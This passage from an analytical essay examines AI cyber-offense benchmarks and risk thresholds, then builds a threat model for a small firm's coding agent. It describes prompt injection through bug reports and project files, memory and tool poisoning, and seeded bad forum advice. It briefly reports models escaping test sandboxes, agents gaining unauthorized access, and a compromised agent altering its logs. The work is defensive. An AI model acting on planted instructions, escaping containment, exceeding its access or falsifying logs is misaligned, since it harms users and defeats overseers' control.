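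Newer tests have the same difficulties with labels and tools. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about electricity substations, mapped to eight techniques in ATT&CK's industrial section. One of the eight is Project File Infection, but the matching tasks ask the model to check configuration files, for instance for unauthorized changes, which takes a different skill from tampering with them. With specialized tools, the models' average success rate rose from 58.1% to 77.8%, and GPT-5.1's rate on tasks with live equipment rose from 60.1% to 98.1%. A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and an attacker may have a better scaffold than the testers.

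Scores also go out of date quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that a successor scored 76% in November. The 2024 results from 3CB, and most of those from OCCULT, are now useful mainly as a record of what earlier models could do.

### Looking for the expensive steps

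Measuring coverage gives every technique equal weight. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to weight techniques by the resources an attacker needs to use them. They started from records of major breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, from over 20 countries. An attempt can be as minor as looking up a published software flaw or polishing a fraudulent email, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

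From these sources, the researchers chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, SQL injection and attacks through unknown flaws. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have usually required the most time, skill or money from attackers. To find them, they used timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how much of these each stage takes compared with the others, which they admit is subjective.

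Two models might get the same coverage score even if one lowers the cost of an attack much more than the other. Suppose an attack requires a specialist to spend three months finding a flaw and an assistant to spend an afternoon writing emails. A model that writes the emails in a second saves an afternoon, while one that finds the flaw in a day makes the attack affordable to people who could never have paid for the specialist.

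Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, only one of them rated hard, and they concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. The total shows little about where the model was useful, because it succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, but only 6% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and often neglect hiding and staying inside a network, where AI showed more promise. This may still be true of evaluations, though the model's test results are dated.

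The framework is a better guide to danger than a count of techniques, but the results for Gemini are only success rates. To measure how much time Gemini saves, testers would also need to know how long the same work takes a person or an ordinary program.

The selection of attack chains is also limited because it draws mostly on past attacks and can't include a method that nobody has reported. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and they plan to keep updating the selection.

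### High scores for work that was already easy

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) showed how a high score can overstate the danger. They wrote 100 questions an attacker might ask a chatbot, based on common ATT&CK techniques, and worded them neutrally, so that they could also have come from an administrator doing routine work. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with 90% to 99% of the questions but answered 33% to 55% correctly.

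Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, despite these seemingly alarming results. They argue that a risk assessment has to identify what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. A test of ability covers what could go wrong but only part of how often it would happen. The frequency also depends on whether attackers find the model worth using because it saves money, lets them attack more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are and whether AI enables attacks that were impossible before. By these standards, a chatbot that answered half the questions mostly helped people who were already skilled to work a little faster.

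Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. If writing emails had been what held attackers back, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have led to many more attacks. The FBI saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop after March of that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. This suggests that the supply of domain names limited attackers more than the quality of their emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda caution that other explanations are possible, such as slow adoption of AI. But if they are right that writing was not the main obstacle, even a model with a perfect score for writing phishing emails would have added little danger.

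One recommendation is to compare a model with the tools attackers already have. In the OCCULT test with BloodHound, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model identified 52.5% of the most valuable targets in the simulated network, according to Cyber Security News. This is impressive for a model with no special training, but an attacker would still do better with BloodHound.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that broad tests may be worth running as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Later evidence gives the objection some support. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the AI available in April had made offensive abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without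 special expertise. An earlier study by the research organization RAND had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

This change undermines Lukošiūtė and Swanda's rating more than their method. They had listed a larger pool of attackers as a factor that would raise the risk, and had warned that models might soon enlarge that pool. Someone applying their method to the agents of 2026 would reach a more worrying conclusion than they did.

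Another weakness is that none of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions covers initial access or lateral movement. The paper's text lists eight ATT&CK categories, and a table includes 16 questions on a ninth, Privilege Escalation. They chose techniques for which they could write a detailed question and grade the answer automatically, and breaking in depends too much on the particular target for that. This is sensible for a small test, but it can leave out the techniques that matter most. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, lateral movement was the best sign of a high-risk attacker.

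### From single steps to a whole attack

Conversely, a low coverage score doesn't show that a model is safe, because an attacker needs only one route that works. A model that can perform 20 techniques that make up a complete attack is more dangerous than one that can perform 200 unconnected ones. Guru and colleagues drew a similar lesson from GTG-1002. A coverage score also leaves out any method that isn't in the catalog.

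A high score on each technique doesn't show that a model can reliably complete a whole attack. If an attack has *n* steps and the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, a 20-step attack succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Now suppose the model can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, of the time. The table adds two more cases with invented numbers. In all four cases, the model would average 90% on a test that allowed one try at each technique.

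| What happens during the attack | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The model gets one try at each step | 12% |
| It gets up to three independent tries at each step | 98% |
| It gets up to three tries, but each failure has a 20% chance of alerting defenders, who end the attack | 64% |
| It always succeeds at 18 of the steps and never at the other two | 0% |

The 98% figure assumes that the model notices when a step has failed and then makes a fresh attempt, but neither is guaranteed. Rodriguez and colleagues saw Gemini get stuck in loops, trying minor variations of the same thing. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) proposes recording how often an agent retries and how often it moves on too early. These records would help testers judge which row of the table is closest to the truth.

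The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because a person could do the two steps that the model can't. The model could therefore be very useful to a skilled group even if it is harmless when it works alone.

The calculation also gives some support to the generous scoring in 3CB. A model that succeeds half the time at each step would complete a 20-step attack about once in a million attempts with one try per step, but about 98% of the time with up to ten independent tries per step. One success in ten tries is therefore a reasonable standard if the attacker can retry unnoticed, but much too low if failures set off alarms.

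### Testing on whole networks

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing the whole attack. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested models with no special security training on simulated networks of dozens of machines. The models succeeded in multistage attacks once they had a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's plan into the commands that carry it out. Testing only the individual commands would have been misleading, because the toolkit handled the part that was hard for the models.

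End-to-end tests can still underestimate what attackers will achieve. *PACEbench* (2025) tested seven leading models on whole attacks and concluded in October that they did not yet pose a general threat. Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 the month before. The two findings are compatible because GTG-1002 had skilled operators who built their own scaffold and made the main decisions. But as a forecast of what spies could do with such models, the test result was already wrong.

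*PACEbench*'s conclusion is now out of date even for models working alone, given the AI Security Institute's 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview on multi-step simulated attacks. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, says that leading models are gradually saturating existing benchmarks, which means they score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A better model could therefore score higher only on ExploitGym.

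Larger tests are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. *Autonomous Adversary* reports that researchers have repeatedly had to trade rigor against realism. Testers can usually see why a model failed a small task, but a failure in a simulated company might come from a lack of skill, an early mistake or a fault in the simulation, and the result may change on the next run.

### Risk thresholds that mention novelty

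AI companies use such tests partly to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared the levels of hacking ability at which companies say they will act in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Several companies include novelty in their definitions of these levels. Anthropic's definition, in the 2025 version they examined, gives chains of new zero-day exploits as an example. Microsoft's highest level includes helping an expert attacker carry out "novel and effective strategies". Google's definition refers only to how much a model helps with high-impact attacks.

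OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the company's highest level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it.

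GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, says that Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance, given suitable tools and access. This closely matches the part of the definition about exploits. A model needs to meet only one of the definition's two conditions, so the rating doesn't show whether Astra can also devise novel strategies.

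Reaching OpenAI's highest level wouldn't necessarily show that AI is producing attacks the catalogs don't list. ATT&CK already has labels for exploiting unknown flaws, so a model could reach that level using only techniques in ATT&CK. A "novel strategy" comes closer to what the catalogs might lack, but the phrase could mean either a method nobody has used or an unusual sequence of familiar ones.

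Jackson and colleagues argue more broadly that many companies' thresholds rest on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. OpenAI's wording may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after it found that Astra might be Critical and after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, the AI-model platform.

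### Could any of these tests reveal a new technique?

A multiple-choice exam can't reveal a new technique, because its writers have to know the right answer in advance. Tasks with a flag are more promising, since a model can reach the flag in a way the designers never thought of, but the score would not show that it had. Anurin and colleagues say that success on a challenge accurately reflects the ability to use a particular technique, but also that a model may take several paths to the goal. A model that took an unlisted path in the lateral-movement challenge would get credit for the listed technique.

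Keppler and colleagues score their live tasks in a similar way. Their software checks, for example, whether a circuit breaker has changed position, but not how the model changed it. This is again closed-set labeling, built into the test before the model acts. Testers could fix this with fairly little work by reading the successful runs and recording which technique the model used, with "none of these" as an option. For 3CB, much of the material already exists because Anurin and colleagues saved detailed records of the runs.

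An evaluation can also reveal a new technique only if the technique works in the test environment. MITRE's simulated network imitates the responses of real machines, so an attack that relied on a property its designers had not copied would fail there but might succeed elsewhere. This is less of a problem in environments that run real software.

Human targets are harder to include in these evaluations. In the 3CB phishing challenge, the target opens every link it receives by email, so the model doesn't have to persuade anyone. No model could have discovered ClickFix or wearing people down with repeated login prompts in such a test, because both techniques depend on how people react. A model could propose a new form of deception, but testers would need volunteers and ethical safeguards to find out whether it worked.

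Open-ended testing by experts comes closest to a real search for new techniques. The experts give a model a real system and a broad goal, then judge what it does. Mozilla's staff knew the existing classes of vulnerability, so they could say that Mythos Preview had found no entirely new class in Firefox. They could not have learned this from a benchmark score. But this testing is slow, its results are hard to compare between models, and the experts may mistake an obscure old method for a new one. If they find nothing new, that result applies only to the systems and goals they chose.

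Axios reported the Hugging Face breach alongside incidents in which models had escaped the isolated test environments meant to contain them. A score for the assigned task would leave out whatever a model did after escaping. Testers who want to find new techniques therefore also need to keep and examine records of everything the model did, including actions unrelated to the task.

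## How can threat models allow for attacks that no catalog lists?

A company has to choose its defenses before anyone has found every way to attack it. Suppose a 12-person firm sells appointment-booking software to dental clinics. Its AI coding agent reads customers' bug reports, web pages and public code. The agent can edit the firm's software, install packages and run programs. Its changes go out to the clinics automatically once they pass some tests.

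The setup resembles an example in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), in which a user asks a coding assistant to find popular public projects and set one up. An attacker has added an instruction to one project's description file, and the assistant follows it, downloading and running the attacker's program.

### A model built from the catalogs

The firm could start by picking out the ATLAS entries that apply to its agent. The grades below come from the July 2026 version.

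| What could happen | ATLAS entry | Grade | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug report contains instructions for the agent | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated | Filter what the agent reads |
| False instructions stay in the agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Inspect and clear the memory |
| Someone changes the agent's settings so that it stops asking for approval | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Lock the settings |
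| A tool the agent uses does more than it claims to | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Realized | Approve each new version |
| An attacker controls the agent and, through it, the machine | Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent | Demonstrated | Run the agent in isolation |

With a few ATT&CK entries for the developers' own accounts, such as Phishing and Valid Accounts, this table is a respectable threat model. But a full table doesn't prove that the defenses work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques could hide gaps in how well Windows defenses detected them. Some entries also lack links to defenses. In D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defenses, the page for the table's last entry, *Local AI Agent*, has none of the "artifacts" that connect attacks with countermeasures.

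The table also has no row for a method that nobody has cataloged. Suppose an attacker fills public forums with plausible programming advice that always contains the same mistake in a login check, and the agent finds the advice and copies the mistake. A filter for instructions would miss the advice because it contains none, and nobody has tampered with the agent's tools, memory or settings. The closest ATLAS entry is probably Retrieval Content Crafting, but MITRE wrote it for content that an attacker plants in the victim's own database to influence a user.

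### Starting from what must not happen

The firm can also work backward from the harm it most wants to avoid and ask what access someone would need to cause it.

| What must not happen | Access that would permit it | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code reaches the clinics | Permission to release software | The agent proposes changes, and a developer releases them |
| Patients' details leave the firm | Access to live records and a way to send data out | The agent uses invented records and can contact only approved sites |
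| The firm loses its code and its backups | Permission to delete both | Backups go to an account the agent can't reach |

These changes don't depend on how an attacker influences the agent. For example, taking away the agent's permission to release software limits the damage an attacker can do through any material it reads, including kinds nobody has thought of. Dehghantanha similarly recommends starting from the assumption that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

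Dehghantanha also draws attacks as a graph that links each step to the next and places defenses on the links. For the booking firm, one path runs from outside text to the agent's plan, then to the code, the release and the clinics. A defense near the end of the path can stop attacks that began in very different ways.

The attack in the second row of the table requires two kinds of access at once, so removing either one helps. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. A coding agent needs untrusted content to do its job, but this one doesn't need patients' details.

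Working backward also covers accidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, mentions recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A catalog of attackers' methods would not be the natural place to look for that risk, but a limit on the agent's access applies whether or not there is an attacker.

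The method fails if the firm overlooks some of the agent's access. For example, the key that lets the agent start test machines might also let it delete backups. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both the tools an agent could use and those it actually used. They compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. The firm could log a month of normal work and then remove every permission the agent didn't use.

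### Writing down what each defense assumes

A developer who reviews the faulty login check will stop it only if they have time to notice the mistake. Most defenses depend on assumptions like this, and AI may have made some of them false.

| Defense | Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reviews each change before release | There are few enough changes to read carefully | The firm's own agent writes many more |
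| Someone reads security alerts every morning | An intruder needs days to do serious damage | An attacker's agents work through the night |
| The firm cancels a stolen key when it finds one | The attacker has one way in at a time | Agents keep several ways in open |
| The firm relies on being too small to attract attackers | Each target takes a lot of effort | Agents try hundreds of targets cheaply |
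| The agent installs only packages with a valid signature | Forging a signature costs too much | AI finds a flaw in the cryptography |

The firm's own use of AI could make the first assumption false. If AI raises the number of changes from six a day to 60, a developer with an hour a day for reviews can give each change one minute instead of ten. The approval step would still exist, but it would no longer provide much protection.

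There is good evidence against the assumption about speed. OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* summarizes a case from Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, in which an attacker with AI agents breached a company's network within 10 hours. The attack used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques. A similar attack on the booking firm that began at 8 p.m. could be over before anyone read the morning's alerts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance on "machine-speed intrusions", in which attackers use AI frameworks made for security testing.

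Unit 42 also warns that agents make it easier for an attacker to maintain and test several routes at once. It advises defenders to cancel logins, stop automated software releases and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. A 12-person firm could prepare one emergency switch that does all three for its coding agent. False alarms would interrupt work, but most clinics can wait a day for an update to their booking software.

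In another Unit 42 investigation, an attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets with a mix of manual and autonomous methods, IT Brew reports. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or about 0.7%. If each attempt took a person an hour, each confirmed break-in would take about 153 hours of work; at five minutes per attempt, it would take about 13. The hour and the five minutes are invented, but they show why a low success rate should not reassure a small firm much if each attempt takes little human work.

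The last row of the table is the most speculative. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which their models found weaknesses, so the firm can't tell whether its packages depend on one of them. If the firm writes down the assumption, it will at least know which defense to check when the companies name the algorithms.

### A row for everything else

Even with these changes, the firm should keep a row in its threat model for methods that fit no other row. A defender can't detect an unknown method directly, but an attacker who uses one may still need access that the firm can monitor. The firm could set alerts for any attempt by the agent to release software, open live records or contact an unapproved site, without needing to know what caused the attempt.

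Attackers' agents may also be recognizable when they use ordinary methods. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Their findings support watching for patterns of behavior as well as individual techniques. They are weaker evidence about new techniques, because these campaigns relied on familiar tools.

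Some attacks would set off no alert. For example, the agent is doing its normal job when it copies the faulty login check. For such attacks, the row should list ways to limit and repair the damage, such as releasing each change to one clinic first, keeping the previous version ready, and practicing how to restore it.

Researchers have paid much less attention to this kind of defense. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, collected 452 safeguards from the literature. Of these, 388 (86%) try to prevent or detect attacks. Only 48 contain the damage, 14 repair what the attacker changed, and two support recovery after an incident. These figures describe what researchers write about, which may differ from what companies do.

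Containment is useful against known attacks too, because prevention often fails. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of those pairings had been tested. They rated the protection as strong in 32 of the 278.

The row also needs a rule for when to revise the model, or it will become a place to put problems and forget them. The firm might review its model:

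- within a week of any incident or near miss that fits no existing row;
- before the agent gets a new permission or a new source of information;
- when a published attack breaks one of the assumptions it has written down;
- after each monthly ATLAS release, in case an unlisted method now has an entry.

A method should get its own row only if it requires a different defense. If attackers move their bad advice from forums to video captions, the firm can add an example to the existing row.

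Most breaches still use known methods, so a small firm has good reason to spend its money on passwords and software updates first. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers strongly prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords to sophisticated attacks on AI models. The additions described here are still worth making. Requiring a second person to approve each release, for instance, also protects against an attacker who has phished one developer's password. The extra row itself takes perhaps an hour a month.

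### Incident records with room for the unknown

The firm can't estimate how often unlisted methods occur from its own few incidents. Many organizations would have to record incidents in a compatible way, and the records would need an option for "none of these". Suppose a tester finds the faulty login check before release. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | None of these: the agent copied repeated bad advice that contained no instructions |
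| Closest catalog entry | Retrieval Content Crafting, poor fit |
| Entry path | A public forum, found in a web search |
| When it took effect | Two days later, when the agent wrote the login check |
| Autonomy by design | A developer must approve each change |
| Autonomy in practice | The developer approved it after 40 seconds |
| Effect | None, because a tester found the mistake |

A single label, whether the closest catalog entry or Verizon's "Everything Else", would lose most of this information.

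Separate fields also help answer the objection that new labels will multiply needlessly. Suppose a scheme has eight mechanisms, five entry paths, three degrees of autonomy and four effects. Listed separately, these make 20 options, while a label for every combination would require 480 (8 × 5 × 3 × 4). When agents start to run attacks that people used to run, analysts can change only the autonomy field.

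Truong-Le and colleagues organized their data in much this way. They screened 186 sources, kept 98, and identified 284 attacks, with a cutoff of July 2026. They assigned each attack to one of eight classes by its mechanism, such as prompt injection, memory poisoning or attacks through tools. Other fields record where the attack enters, what activates it, which of the agent's abilities it misuses, and what it achieves.

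The coding rules limit how many attacks count as separate. Two observations count separately if they differ materially in mechanism or in the part of the system attacked. They can also count separately if another difference, such as the access required or what triggers the attack, makes the process different. A new wording, victim model or goal is not enough. The same malicious instruction in an email and on a web page may therefore be one attack. But an instruction for the agent in one file of a public code project and a harmful program in another are two attacks, because only the first depends on the agent following text.

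Two coders disagreed about how to class a hidden backdoor that took effect when an agent used a tool. One called it a tool attack and the other a backdoor. The final decision was "backdoor", because the tool use only activated the attack. The record needs a separate field for what activates an attack so that it can include both the backdoor and the tool use.

Even with detailed rules, the coders often disagreed about what to count. One found 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared on both lists. For the 159 shared records with complete labels, they chose the same class 79% of the time (kappa 0.75), which is good agreement but covers only attacks that both had found. The coders both found and gave the same class to about 125 attacks, a third of the 367.

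This also limits the statistical estimates that could be made from such records. Applying the two-list method to the coders' results would give 280 × 251/164, or about 429 attacks in the sources. The final list has only 284, because a later review merged or rejected many of the records. Analysts have to agree on what counts as one method before they can estimate how many are missing.

Another weakness is that the eight classes include no "none of these" option. All 284 attacks fit, but Truong-Le and colleagues developed the classes from those same attacks, so the perfect fit is unsurprising. Adding the option would make the scheme much more useful for future incidents.

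Pustozerova and colleagues concentrate on the agent and draw on 23 experts to list 17 things to record, including the agent's messages, the origin of its data, who delegated the task, and what the agent did to the operating system. Several come in pairs, such as the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent had during the incident. In the example record, this pair shows that the approval step had stopped working. The list has no field for the attack's mechanism, so it complements the scheme in *Agents of Chaos*.

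But their advice on privacy conflicts with open-set labeling. They suggest that standardized reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to cover many incidents, since a rare combination could identify the victim. An unlisted method is rare by definition, and an analyst needs free text to describe it. One solution would be to publish only the number of "none of these" cases and give the descriptions to a trusted body such as MITRE.

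The records can also become targets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its logs, and that someone could attack a company just to make it disclose secrets in its report. The booking firm should therefore store logs where the agent can't change them. It may also need to keep them longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act, because an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory that has no effect until later. In *Agents of Chaos*, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory or stored documents took effect only when the agent retrieved the planted material.

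Legal duties to report will probably not supply the missing data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a compromise that causes no harm doesn't count as one. The faulty login check would go unreported even if the law covered the firm's agent. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better model because it combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people who report.

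### What has changed in practice

Anthropic is developing detection signals for autonomous attacks to try to catch behavior that has no ATT&CK entry, such as a model deciding where to go next inside a network. Guru and colleagues give no error rates, so it is unclear how well these signals work. Legitimate security testers can behave similarly, and Anthropic sends some of the riskier requests through a verification program that lets defenders continue their work.

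These signals would help the booking firm only if its attacker used Claude, or if the firm's own agent ran on Claude and the signals could show that someone had hijacked it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has developed guidance and initial scenarios for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and plans to release the code. The scenarios are based on known attack methods, but the booking firm could use them to check whether its alerts and emergency switch work regardless of what causes an incident.

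The shared vocabulary for describing attacks has changed less. MITRE released ATT&CK v20 four months after Anthropic reported that the two organizations were discussing new categories, but the release notes mention no new category that applies across techniques. For now, an organization that wants to count attacks by degree of autonomy has to add a field for it to its own records.
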